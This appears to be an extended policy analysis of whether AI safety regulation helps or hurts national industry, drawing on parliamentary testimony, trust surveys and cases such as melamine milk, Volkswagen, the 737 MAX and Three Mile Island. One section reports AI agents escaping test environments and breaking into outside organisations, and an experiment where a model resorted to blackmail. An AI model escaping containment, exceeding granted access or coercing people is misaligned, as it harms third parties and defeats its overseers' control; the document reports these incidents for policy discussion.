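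Comparisons between countries give little support to the case for rules. At least 80 percent of employees in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Egypt, the United Arab Emirates and China used AI regularly at work. China already had binding rules on generative AI, but India and Nigeria had no general AI law. Norway, Singapore and Switzerland also had no such law, and their rates of more than 60 percent were higher than those of most other rich countries. The five countries with the lowest use were the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary, New Zealand and Germany, and four of them belong to the EU. The EU's act can hardly have caused this before it applied, and richer, older populations have other reasons to adopt AI slowly.

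*Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that people in the emerging economies were also more likely to regard existing safeguards as adequate. The trust argument may therefore be right that people who feel protected use AI more, but that feeling may have little to do with what the law contains. Thomas Mahnken told Congress in June 2025 that China is "a low-trust society", referring to trust between citizens and the state. Chinese respondents were nevertheless among the most trusting of AI in the survey, so that kind of trust evidently predicts little about whether people will rely on a chatbot.

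Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer, argued against the trust argument before the Canadian industry committee on 1 June 2026. He said that worries about reliability had not stopped organisations from deploying AI, and that deployment had increased in Canada, Britain and the United States without specific legislation. He denied that AI rules necessarily produce "a trust premium that spurs adoption" and called the EU a perfect example (*Evidence*, 2026). The EU is a poorer example than he suggested, for the timing reasons given above, but Canada's own figures fit his account. ITIF cited a government survey, published in 2023, in which 3.1 percent of Canadian businesses had adopted AI. Solomon's figure three years later was about 12 percent. Even if the two surveys defined adoption differently, use evidently grew in a country whose AI bill had failed. Businesses in the earlier survey cited low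 expected returns and a shortage of skilled staff as reasons for not adopting AI.

### Whether home firms gain

A safety rule has to bring in enough extra sales to cover the cost of compliance. ITIF, citing a European Commission study, estimated that a small business might pay up to €400,000 to bring one high-risk AI product into compliance. It calculated that this would cut profit by 40 percent at a firm with a turnover of €10 million, which implies a profit of €1 million, or 10 percent of sales. If extra sales earned the same margin, the firm would need €4 million more in sales to recover the cost, a rise of 40 percent. However, software costs little to copy, so additional sales may earn a much higher margin. At 50 percent, the firm would need €800,000 more in sales, a rise of 8 percent. A trusted label could plausibly raise sales by 8 percent but is unlikely to raise them by 40 percent.

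Large firms spread the same compliance cost over far more sales, and in Canada the large firms are mostly foreign. A witness from one of them told the industry committee in February 2024 that companies like the witness's own had the resources to meet the bill's requirements, and that the harm would fall on the Canadian AI industry, in remarks reproduced on openparliament.ca. A company that opposes a bill has an obvious reason to claim concern for its smaller rivals, but the cost advantage is real, so a rule can raise trust and total sales while moving customers towards foreign suppliers.

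Champagne hoped that buyers would associate safety with the country rather than the firm. Canadian buyers themselves do not seem to do so. In April 2026 the industry committee heard that small Canadian AI firms looking for customers at home are often told to find an American reference customer first.

### Safety that protects somebody else

The trust argument fails most seriously when a rule protects someone other than the customer. An air bag protects the person who pays for it, but the rules in Bill C-27 would mainly have protected third parties, such as people whose loan applications are screened by a system their bank has bought. If the system is unfair, the applicants are harmed, not the bank. Adrian Schauer, whose company AlayaCare sells home-care software to health authorities, told the committee on 5 December 2023 that a model might learn from its data that left-handed people can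 manage with slightly less care. Nobody would have programmed this. As he describes it in the committee's *Evidence* (2023), it would simply come out of a black box. The health authority could be satisfied with the software and never learn of the bias.

Measures against catastrophic risk protect far more people than those who buy the product. Suppose a safety test costs an AI developer $100 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by one in a thousand. The test is then worth $1 billion a year to the world, ten times its cost. If the developer has 100 million customers among the world's 8 billion people, and the disaster would hurt everyone equally, the customers receive 1.25 percent of the benefit. Each would pay $1 a year for 12.5 cents of protection, so they would rather buy from a competitor that skips the test. Even a customer who cared about the risk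 would gain almost nothing by paying, because one purchase does not change whether the developer runs the test.

Safety researchers asked the Canadian committee for these protections. Jérémie Harris of Gladstone AI, an AI safety company, wanted the law to forbid models above a certain level of computing power unless developers could prove the models lacked dangerous capabilities. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who founded the Mila institute in Montreal, wanted developers to register powerful systems and demonstrate their safety before finishing training. He also asked the committee to add threats to national security and society to the bill's high-impact categories. Neither man based his case on sales. The trust argument is weakest for autonomous systems that could cause a catastrophe, and even Sookman, its strongest critic, accepted that those systems warranted caution.

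Buyers do not always look after their own safety either. Gillespie and colleagues found that 70 percent of employees who used AI at work used free public tools, and 42 percent used tools from their employer. About half had put company information, such as sales or customer data, into a public tool. Some had no approved alternative, but many evidently took an avoidable risk for convenience.

The objection does not apply to every rule. Some failures hurt the customer directly, as when a system leaks the customer's files or gives wrong answers, and rules against these resemble the air-bag case. Liability law can also make buyers care about harm to others, because a hospital that expects patients to sue will question its software supplier more closely.

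### Whether certification can make safety visible

Supporters of the trust argument draw on the economics of hidden quality to reply that a certificate can show buyers what they cannot see for themselves. Suppose buyers would pay $120 for a safe product and $100 for an unsafe one, and these cost $112 and $95 to make, respectively. If half the products on sale are safe and buyers cannot tell which, they will offer the average, $110. The safe maker loses $2 on each sale and leaves the market, while the unsafe maker earns $15. With a reliable certificate, the safe maker can charge $120 and earn $8.

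Cars again provide a precedent. In the late 1970s the American government began to crash new models into barriers and publish the results, which it later condensed into star ratings. Shoppers could then compare the safety of two cars without knowing any engineering. The scheme worked because the test was cheap relative to a car's development and hard to dispute, and because the results concerned the shopper's own safety.

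AI certification meets the first two conditions only in part. An auditor can measure how often a system gives wrong answers or leaks data, but there is no comparably settled way to assess whether a model would behave dangerously in circumstances that were not tested. Developers also update their models far more often than car-makers redesign a car, and each update can make a certificate out of date. Certifying more than the tests can show would raise trust without raising safety. Ana Brandusescu, an AI governance researcher at McGill University, made a related objection to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology in December 2023, arguing that the debate conflated trust with social acceptance of AI.

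A certificate alone does not help meet the third condition. Customers can learn from it that a model is unlikely to help a terrorist make a weapon, but they have no more reason to pay for that than they had before. The buyer has to be someone who represents the wider public. Governments can play this role by refusing to buy uncertified systems, and insurers and large companies may follow if they would bear part of the losses. Demand from these customers would be real, but it would come from public policy rather than from shoppers like those in the car analogy.

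### How the argument fares with legislators

Champagne's claim was never tested in a final vote, so it is unclear whether it would have persuaded the House. In committee, its opponents appealed to the same goal. Bernard Généreux, a Quebec Conservative, asked Todd Bailey, general counsel of the Canadian AI industry group Scale AI, whether the rules would help or hurt the spread of new technology. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #106 for Industry, Science and Technology*, Bailey replied that Canadian firms were already slow to decide and now hesitated because they did not want to get into trouble. His answer points to a difficulty with the bill, which regulated companies that used AI as well as those that built it. The customers whose trust the government hoped to win would therefore have had duties under it.

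By 2026 the government still held that trust drives adoption, but it had dropped the AI act. Gabriel Ste-Marie of the Bloc Québécois told Solomon that his strategy did plenty to promote AI but had nothing on oversight, and asked whether he would introduce a bill like the one that had died. Solomon listed targets for jobs and adoption, then pointed to new bills on privacy and social media. Raquel Dancho, a Conservative, calculated that the country's AI safety institute would receive $50 million of the strategy's $2.3 billion, about 2 percent. Most of Solomon's programme was training, subsidised computing and investment in companies. A minister can believe that trust drives adoption and do all of that without safety rules for AI developers.

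It is easier to persuade people to support safety rules than to choose products for their safety. In a Quinnipiac poll reported by Newsweek, 91 percent of Americans wanted the country to establish safety guardrails for AI, and 74 percent did not trust the leaders of AI companies. A legislator can treat the first figure as a mandate, but neither figure predicts sales. Many of the same people use AI products regularly, so they want the government to provide a protection that they don't insist on as customers.

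## The argument that one accident would set back a whole industry

Customers who will not pay extra for a safer product may still refuse to buy that kind of product after a disaster. A legislator who makes the accident argument therefore has to show only that a failure at one firm would cost the rest of the industry more than the rules that might have prevented it, not that safety increases sales.

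This argument has two versions. In the customer version, an accident frightens buyers away from every firm, including the careful ones. In the backlash version, an accident provokes a harsh law, so a mild rule now protects the industry from a severe one later. Mark Beall and Jack Clark both used the backlash version before the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party in June 2025, Beall with his nuclear example and Clark with his warning about a legal vacuum. Beall proposed "smart guardrails today at the Federal level", and Clark wanted a federal framework that would make AI companies more transparent and secure.

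### Melamine in milk, and Volkswagen's diesels

In September 2008 the Chinese public learned that suppliers had been adding melamine, an industrial chemical, to watered-down milk so it would pass protein tests. Six babies died and about 300,000 children fell ill. Inspectors found melamine in the products of 22 companies.

*Collective Reputation in Trade* (Bai, Gazze and Wang, 2019) uses Chinese customs records from 2000 to 2013 and the government's inspection lists to compare exporters whose products contained melamine with exporters that inspectors had cleared or never visited. Export revenue at the contaminated firms fell by 84 percent relative to the national trend. At the other firms it fell by about 54 percent, an effect 64 percent as large. Other methods in the paper put the loss on uncontaminated dairy exports at between 50 and 74 percent.

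Import bans explain only part of this. The twenty or so destinations that banned Chinese dairy products had previously bought some 36 percent of China's dairy exports. With those destinations excluded, the innocent exporters still lost at least as much, so buyers elsewhere must have been turning away on their own. Exports of other Chinese foods did not fall significantly.

Firms that passed an inspection did no better afterwards than uninspected firms. Few exporters had been inspected, so the estimate is too imprecise to rule out some benefit. Still, the result provides no evidence that inspections restore trust after a scandal, which strengthens the case for preventing one. The spillover was smaller in countries where people knew more about the companies involved and buyers could better tell them apart. It was larger for new exporters than for established ones.

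These figures show why a careful firm might want a rule that binds its competitors. Suppose an industry has five firms with exports of $100 million each, and one of them causes a scandal on this scale. It loses $84 million and the other four lose $54 million each, so the guilty firm bears only 28 percent of the industry's $300 million loss. If it spends on safety only to protect its own revenue, it will spend much less than the five firms together would want. The other four cannot make up the difference, because they have no right to test a competitor's milk.

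Safety rules help only if somebody enforces them. Sanlu, the company at the centre of China's 2008 melamine milk scandal, had been exempt from routine quality inspections. The Chinese government scrapped such exemptions within days and passed a new food safety law the following year.

Volkswagen's scandal concerned pollution, which harms the public more than the driver. In September 2015 American regulators revealed that the company had fitted diesel cars with software that reduced emissions only during official tests. In *Firms and Collective Reputation*, Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023) compared American sales of German and non-German cars before and after the news and estimated a model of how much buyers valued each vehicle. They concluded that the scandal lowered the value buyers placed on the other German makers' cars by an average of $2,057 and cut those makers' annual sales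 by 34.6 percent.

The estimated loss of a third looks high. In an earlier version of the study, Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2019) put the loss at about 105,000 vehicles worth $5.2 billion, when BMW and Mercedes-Benz together sold roughly 700,000 cars a year in the United States. BMW's American sales fell by about a tenth in 2016, and Mercedes's hardly changed. The estimated loss must therefore consist largely of growth that the model predicted but that did not happen. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, since internet searches and social media comments also pointed to a damaged German reputation.

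The Volkswagen emissions scandal supports the accident argument better than the trust argument. Few drivers had ever paid extra for cleaner exhaust, yet they punished Volkswagen for deceiving them about it, and they also punished firms that had taken no part. However, a strict emissions rule was already in place and did not prevent the scandal, because Volkswagen broke it. Without a legal limit, there would also have been no cheating to expose.

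### Boeing's loss and Airbus's gain

Car buyers held Volkswagen's conduct against other German firms, but airlines did not hold Boeing's 737 MAX crashes against other aircraft makers. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control program forced the plane's nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. Regulators around the world grounded the model in March 2019, and the American authorities kept it on the ground until November 2020. Airlines kept buying jets, and in 2019 Airbus delivered a record 863 aircraft while Boeing's deliveries fell by more than half, to 380.

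Boeing survived because its customers had few alternatives. Bilotkach (2019), an economist at Newcastle University, pointed out that Airbus could not build all of the 37,400 new aircraft it expected the world to need over twenty years. Buyers of milk powder have many suppliers, which may be one reason the dairy scandal did more damage.

The United States lost business even without a loss of faith in flying, because Boeing makes nearly all of the country's large passenger jets. The Star's *Boeing's 737 MAX grounding spills over into economy, weighs on GDP* (2019) reported that American exports of commercial aircraft were 12 percent lower in the first five months of 2019 than a year earlier, although the grounding covered only about half of that period. Star Tribune's *The ripples of Boeing's 737 Max problem extend through corporate America* reported that Boeing also had 13,600 domestic suppliers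 employing 1.3 million people. These firms suffered because they sold parts to Boeing, regardless of their own reputations.

Fortune (2020) estimated that Boeing's missing sales could take 0.5 percent off American gross domestic product (GDP) in the first quarter of 2020. The figure makes sense as an annualised growth rate, the usual American convention, which would put the output lost in the quarter at about an eighth of one percent. It cannot mean half a percent of the quarter's output, because Boeing's total sales were smaller than that. *Firm-Level Shocks and GDP Growth*, published on Liberty Street Economics by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, puts them at 0.47 percent of GDP before the slowdown and 0.27 percent during the first three quarters of 2019. An eighth of one percent is still a very large loss from one model of aircraft.

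Competition from abroad had helped to cause the accidents. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by Democratic staff after an 18-month investigation, found "tremendous financial pressure" on Boeing to compete with Airbus's new A320neo, as quoted in Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. The investigation drew on some 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews. Rick Larsen, whose Washington district includes Boeing factories, said that managers had even put countdown clocks in conference rooms, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*. A legislator who wants to loosen a rule so that domestic firms can keep pace with a foreign one has to account for this case, in which Boeing hurried to match Airbus and lost customers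 to it.

The case is also awkward for supporters of rules, because it shows that a country can bear the costs of regulating an industry and still have the accident. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, had certified the 737 MAX, and both it and Boeing maintained that the process had followed the regulations. The committee's staff replied that if a model that followed the rules could crash twice, the regulatory system was at fault. They blamed "grossly insufficient oversight" by an agency that they said had come to serve the company. The FAA had also let Boeing employees do part of the certification work.

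Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that tightened certification but didn't cripple Boeing. The FAA imposed a harsher limit only in January 2024. After a panel blew off another 737 MAX in flight, it capped production of the model at 38 aircraft a month.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation, and nobody died. American utilities did not order another reactor for about thirty years. These facts fit Beall's account of an accident followed by an overcorrection, but orders had collapsed before the accident. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, 4 in 1975 and 2 in 1978, and they later cancelled every reactor ordered between 1974 and 1978. The 1973 oil crisis had raised energy prices, which slowed growth in electricity use from about 7 percent a year to about 3 percent. Utilities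 no longer needed so many plants, and high interest rates made the plants expensive to finance.

Construction costs had also been rising. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus found in a 2016 Energy Policy paper that costs nearly tripled among American reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the accident. Reactors still under construction in 1979 cost far more again. The accident did add to costs, because utilities had to redesign half-built plants to meet new requirements while paying interest on the money they had borrowed.

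It is harder to say how much of the increase came from regulation. In a 2020 paper in Joule, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues divided the cost of American plants into its components. More than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors, such as the supervision of labour, rather than from reactor hardware. Containment buildings, the thick shells around reactors, more than doubled in cost between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulations explained only part of that. Regulation may also have added to the soft costs, because a rule that changes during construction creates work for supervisors and engineers. Still, these findings make it unlikely that a lighter response to Three Mile Island would have saved the industry.

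Beall was also wrong to call the earlier approach laissez-faire. The federal government had licensed every commercial reactor since the 1950s. Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because critics complained that it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. After the accident, a presidential commission led by John Kemeny found that the operators were poorly trained and that the regulations had become so voluminous and complex that they could work against safety.

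Each side can therefore cite Three Mile Island as evidence. Supporters of early rules say the regulator was too close to the industry, and that an accident and then a burst of expensive requirements followed. Opponents say the government already had an agency and a thick rulebook, which let it add requirements quickly once the public was afraid, so they see mild rules as a first step toward severe ones. The collapse in reactor orders before 1979 weakens both arguments, because less of the damage to the industry can be attributed to either the accident or the rules.

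Beall's wider point about energy has some merit. Utilities cancelled more than 120 reactor orders. At roughly one gigawatt each, those reactors would have supplied more than twice the 50 gigawatts that Clark, at the same hearing, said the AI industry would need by 2027. But most of them would probably have been cancelled even without an accident.

The backlash version of the argument depends on how a rule changes the public's reaction to an accident. In an invented example, an accident has a 10 percent chance of happening in the next decade and leads to a harsh law half of the time. The harsh law would cost the industry $200 billion, and a mild rule costs $4 billion. If the mild rule doesn't change the chance of an accident, it has to lower the chance of a harsh law after one from 50 to 30 percent to cover its cost. This calculation leaves out the harm from the accident itself, which is the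 main reason for having safety rules.

| | Chance of accident | Chance that a harsh law follows | Expected cost of harsh law ($bn) | Cost of mild rule ($bn) | Total ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 10% | 50% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Rule prevents some accidents | 8% | 50% | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Rule also calms the reaction | 8% | 25% | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The benefits of the mild rule outweigh its burden here only if legislators react less harshly to an accident under a rule than to one without it. Clark's warning about a vacuum depends on this being true. Three Mile Island does not support this assumption, because the accident happened under a licensing system and the government still reacted strongly.

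Nuclear power is one clear example of an industry that acted to protect its shared reputation. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams of experienced staff to inspect and grade each plant. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with the others, and the industry's own insurer uses the grades in setting premiums. The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other*. American reactors ran at less than 60 percent of their capacity around 1980 and at about 90 percent in the early 2000s. The institute contributed to this increase, as did changes in ownership and in electricity markets.

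The institute's record only partly supports leaving an industry to police itself. Its inspectors criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect, until federal regulators shut the plant down in 1987 after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. The institute's criticism then carried weight, and the utility's top executives left. The utilities also created the institute only after the 1979 meltdown, although their shared reputation had been at just as much risk the year before.

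No country can prevent all the accidents that might frighten its own public. In 2011, after the disaster at Fukushima in Japan, Germany shut eight of its reactors, and it closed the last three in 2023. German safety rules had no bearing on Fukushima, and for the same reason a national AI rule offers no protection against a foreign company's accident. (An accident may set back a rival country as well, which matters to anyone who is counting a relative lead.)

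### The agent break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) describes how Anthropic later reported that its own models had also left test environments and gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. In June 2025 Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, had asked Clark whether he should worry about an Anthropic experiment in which a model resorted to blackmail. Clark told him that he shouldn't, because the companies did such research themselves and published it. The companies did disclose the 2026 break-ins, but those affected real organisations, whereas the blackmail experiment used a fictional victim.

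A rule that only required companies to test their models would not have prevented these incidents, because the agents got out during testing. A relevant rule would have to cover how companies contain models during tests. Supporters who cite the break-ins to argue for a bill should therefore be ready to say which of its clauses would have applied.

The customer version of the argument has little support so far. Clark told the committee in June 2025 that every leading AI company had for two and a half years underestimated how much computing power it would need. Demand was still growing in early December 2026, with no sign that sales or investment had fallen. The victims were outside organisations, not the companies' paying customers, so most buyers had no direct reason to leave. There were smaller signs of caution, such as the news in November that United Airlines would block customers from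 using AI agents, citing cyber threats. Industry totals would not show sales that the break-ins had prevented, and prevented sales made up most of the estimated loss at the other German carmakers.

The incidents revived an existing proposal. In September Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed Senate leaders for a vote on a bill they had introduced a year earlier for a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. They wrote that the recent hacking by agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) also lists two other bills with sponsors from both parties, one that would require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems and a broader one called the Frontier Act.

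This activity had other causes too. Solender dates several of the new efforts to the week after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that AI could threaten human existence. The warnings came about two months after the Hugging Face break-in. Legislators may have been responding mainly to these insiders, whom they could quote and invite to testify.

Those who opposed quick action still appealed to competitiveness. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, signalled that his chamber would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess, and said that Congress should "not smother American innovation". President Trump called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a hoax. Both could take these positions without denying that the break-ins had happened. According to the backlash version of the argument, legislators should pass a rule now because they will overreact later,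 but those who control the agenda can choose not to overreact.

On 19 November George Whitesides launched his AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with two co-chairs, Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. A caucus is a voluntary group of members and cannot pass bills or compel witnesses. This one plans to gather developers, independent experts and officials to brief members quickly after an incident, and to promote legislation from both parties. Seven of its 26 founding members are Republicans, which is notable because the White House opposes regulating AI. The founders cited the break-ins as a reason for forming the caucus. Whitesides promised "targeted" solutions that would not imperil innovation, which is the weak form of the compatibility claim. That promise does not resemble the extreme overregulation that Clark had predicted.

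It is too early to say that he was wrong. By early December, Congress had had less than five months to respond to the break-ins, and the House was in recess for six weeks of that time. China passed its food safety law about five months after the melamine scandal, but Congress took 21 months after the second 737 MAX crash to change how the government certifies aircraft, and both of those disasters had killed people.

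## The argument that strict rules make firms innovate

Legislators who warn of an accident ask firms to bear a cost now so the industry can avoid a larger one later. The Porter hypothesis is a stronger claim, that the cost of a strict rule can shrink over time or even turn into a profit. Michael Porter, a professor of business strategy at Harvard, proposed it in a short magazine essay in 1991. *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (Porter and van der Linde, 1995) set out the full argument. That paper is about pollution, and economists have tested the idea mostly on pollution rules.

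### What the hypothesis claims

Porter and van der Linde argued that a strict rule can make engineers re-examine a process they had taken for granted, and that the improvements they find may offset part or all of the compliance cost. Economists had usually assumed that a firm already makes its products as cheaply as it can, so any new rule must raise its costs. Porter and van der Linde answered that this is true only if technology doesn't change. When regulators made Dow Chemical close the ponds where it evaporated wastewater, the company redesigned the process for $250,000 and saved $2.4 million a year.

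In *Environmental Regulation and Innovation*, Jaffe and Palmer (1997) distinguished three claims that people were calling the Porter hypothesis. In the weak version, regulation makes firms innovate more in certain ways, chiefly to comply more cheaply. In the narrow version, only rules that set a result and let firms choose the method have this effect. In the strong version, the rule leads firms to make improvements that leave them more profitable than they would have been without it. A legislator who says that a safety rule will make an industry more competitive needs the strong version. The weak version can be true of a rule that harms firms, because a firm that was already making the best use of its money cannot gain from an extra constraint, even if it innovates more.

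One of Porter and van der Linde's cases is the Robbins Company, a Massachusetts jewellery maker that faced closure because its plating shop had violated its discharge permits. A conventional treatment plant would have cost about $500,000 and only brought the company into compliance. Robbins instead spent $220,000 on a closed-loop system that cleans and reuses the water, and saved more than $115,000 a year on water, chemicals, disposal and laboratory fees. The table gives the present value of ten years of savings at an interest rate of 10 percent. The middle column is a hypothetical case in which the same system saves only $20,000 a year.

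| $ thousands | Conventional plant | Closed loop, saving 20 a year (invented) | Closed loop, saving 115 a year (actual) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to install | 500 | 220 | 220 |
| Ten years of savings, in today's money | 0 | 123 | 707 |
| Net cost of the rule | 500 | 97 | −487 |

In the invented case, innovation removes four-fifths of the compliance cost, but Robbins is still $97,000 worse off than it would be with no rule. With the actual savings, it is $487,000 better off. The system pays for itself over ten years if it saves about $36,000 a year. These figures assume that the engineers had no other profitable project to work on. If the same people and money would otherwise have produced a project worth $600,000, the rule cost Robbins $113,000.

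### Why a firm would overlook a profit

Robbins could have installed its closed loop before regulators threatened the company. Economists often argue that firms would adopt a profitable cleaner process without a rule, so a process they haven't adopted probably isn't profitable.

Porter and van der Linde replied that managers have limited attention and poor information. They cited Green Lights, an American government programme that advised companies on saving electricity. Nearly 80 percent of the lighting projects that companies reported paid for themselves within two years, yet the companies had not carried them out before joining. This is good evidence that firms miss profitable investments. It is weaker evidence for strict rules, because Green Lights was voluntary and relied on advice.

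*The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2011) reviews the more exact reasons economists have since proposed. One is that managers keep putting off profitable changes because the trouble comes now and the profit later. Managers may also exaggerate to the firm's owners how much new technology would cost. And a firm may hold back because competitors would copy its discovery. Holding back is rational for each firm in that case, but a rule that makes every firm invest can leave all of them better off. This last explanation applies most easily to AI, where research results spread quickly between companies.

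Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995), in *Tightening Environmental Standards*, accepted that such gains exist but called them special cases. According to the Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, they compared costs and savings for 1992, when the United States spent $102 billion on controlling pollution and recovered less than $2 billion through savings. Porter and van der Linde blamed such results on poorly designed regulation, since American rules usually specified the equipment as well as the goal. They may be right, but this explanation makes the hypothesis hard to test, because supporters can always say that a costly rule was badly designed.

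The case studies are biased too. Porter and van der Linde relied on a survey of 29 chemical plants that had made 181 changes to reduce waste, only one of which raised costs. A plant that looked for a cheap change and found none would not appear in such a count. The plants also cited the cost of waste disposal more often than regulation as their reason for the changes. One of the most impressive examples, a dye works in New Jersey, saved $740,000 a year but later closed. David Popp, an economist whose work Ambec and colleagues discuss, offers a way to reconcile the two kinds of evidence. Returns to research are very uneven, so a few projects can make very large profits while the average one loses money.

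Porter and van der Linde had stronger evidence for their claim that companies overestimate the cost of regulation. Lee Iacocca of Ford warned that the Clean Air Act of 1970 could halt American car production after 1 January 1975, but production continued. Paper companies predicted that one set of rules would cost them $16.40 a ton, but the actual cost was $4.00 to $5.50. A committee therefore has good reason to expect an AI rule to cost less than a company estimates, but a lower cost does not mean that the company will profit from the rule.

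### The argument in AI debates

Richard Blumenthal used a mild form of the argument when he opened the Senate's first hearing on AI oversight on 16 May 2023. He suggested scorecards and "nutrition labels" that would push companies to compete on safety, and said "sensible safeguards are not in opposition to innovation". Elissa Strome came closer to Porter's argument when she promised Canadian MPs that regulation would enhance innovation.

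The strong version of the hypothesis is awkward to defend in a hearing. The legislator has to claim that the companies building the world's most advanced software have missed profitable improvements that a rule would lead them to find, usually with a witness from one of those companies sitting opposite. Ambec and colleagues note that the hypothesis has had great success in American political debate because it contradicts the idea that environmental protection always harms growth. In debates about pollution, its supporters could point to physical waste, such as a drum of wasted solvent, but AI development has no obvious equivalent.

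Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, is one good example of a profitable safety innovation in AI. Researchers concerned with safety helped develop it, and it later helped turn raw language models into products such as ChatGPT. This supports Jack Clark's view that safety and sales can go together. But no law required the research, so the example doesn't show whether a rule would have produced anything more.

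### What the pollution studies found

Jaffe and Palmer followed American manufacturing industries over time and found that when an industry's pollution control costs rose by 1 percent, its research spending then rose by about 0.15 percent, according to Ambec and colleagues. The number of successful patents did not clearly change. A 2011 ITIF review, following the economist Joseph Schumpeter, defined innovation as the commercially successful application of an idea. Research spending and patents don't quite measure that, because a company can spend more on research without finding anything, and it can patent an idea that never sells.

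Later studies that counted only environmental patents did find increases. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) combined 58 papers from around the world and found that environmental regulation generally increased green innovation. The weak version therefore has solid support, at least for the kind of innovation the rule targets.

It is less clear whether strict rules increase total innovation. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017) reviews studies with mixed results. Companies covered by the European Union's carbon market increased their low-carbon innovation by 30 percent relative to similar firms, with no sign that they cut other innovation. But carmakers that faced higher fuel prices developed more electric and hybrid technology while reducing their work on combustion engines by almost as much, and American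 paper mills that invested in cleaner processes gave up other productivity improvements. An AI safety rule could likewise move engineers from one kind of work to another without increasing a company's total innovation.

There is much less evidence for the strong version. A survey of more than 4,000 companies in seven industrialised countries found that stricter rules led to more environmental innovation, which improved business performance, but not by enough to cover the direct cost of the rules. Ambec and colleagues conclude that regulation has a net cost to firms, though a smaller one than its direct cost. The largest study of plants in Dechezleprêtre and Sato's review, with 1.2 million observations, found that productivity at polluting plants was 4.8 percent lower in strictly regulated American counties than in others.

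The benefits of stricter rules may take years to appear. In 17 manufacturing industries in Quebec, stricter rules lowered productivity in the first year but raised it by the third and fourth, more than making up for the early loss. The gain was greater in industries exposed to outside competition, a finding that would appeal to legislators worried about foreign rivals. Productivity at oil refineries around Los Angeles also fell, then recovered and overtook that of refineries elsewhere in the country. Many studies measure a rule and its effects in the same year, so they would miss delayed gains like these. Still, these two successes are a small sample from a large literature.

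Cohen and Tubb (2018), in *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness*, compiled more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications in that literature. They found positive and negative effects, but the most likely result was no statistically significant effect. Positive results were more common in studies of states, regions or countries than in studies of plants, firms or industries. Cohen and Tubb regard this as consistent with the strong version, since a country may gain over time even if individual firms do not. For example, makers of cleaner equipment may grow, or weak firms may close and lose their customers to better ones. But rich and well-run countries also tend to have stricter rules, which alone could produce part of the pattern.

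Dechezleprêtre and Sato took a harder line a year earlier, finding no empirical evidence that environmental rules make firms more competitive by way of innovation. They also concluded that the harm is small. In a study of 42 countries, a 10 percent wider gap in energy prices between two trading partners raised imports by only 0.2 percent. The OECD's newer *The European Union Emissions Trading System and its economic and environmental impacts* reports that the carbon market cut emissions by 10 percent between 2005 and 2012 and had either a positive effect on economic outcomes or no statistically significant one. Elsewhere the OECD calls the evidence on the Porter hypothesis inconclusive so far. Legislators can safely cite these studies to say that pollution rules did little damage to most industries, but not to promise a gain.

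Some evidence contradicts even the narrow version, which many economists find the most plausible. In 1990 the United States replaced detailed rules on sulphur dioxide with a market in emission permits, giving power companies the freedom Porter recommended. Compliance became much cheaper, but patenting activity fell. ITIF's *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (2018) lists twelve conditions that influence whether a rule encourages innovation, and adds that a rule need not meet all of them. With so many conditions, nobody can predict with much confidence which AI rule would pay for itself.

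A study of 60,000 companies in 23 countries found that when environmental policy tightened, the most productive firms gained and the less productive ones lost ground. This is the most important result for national champions. Medicines are an extreme example of this difference between firms.

### Medicines and approval before sale

On the day Blumenthal spoke of safeguards, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses what rules they would write. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, asked for "a safety review like we use with the FDA" before companies released AI systems widely. (The Food and Drug Administration decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States.) Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a new agency to license the most capable models. Approval before release is the rule that AI experts most often borrow from another industry, and Altman was one of its best-known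 supporters. Two years later, on 8 May 2025, he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

Requiring approval before sale fits poorly with Porter and van der Linde's conditions for rules that spur innovation. They wanted rules that leave methods to industry, encourage steady improvement and minimize uncertainty. A drug company may choose its own molecule, but the regulator decides what counts as proof, and the company learns whether its evidence is enough only after it has spent the money to produce it.

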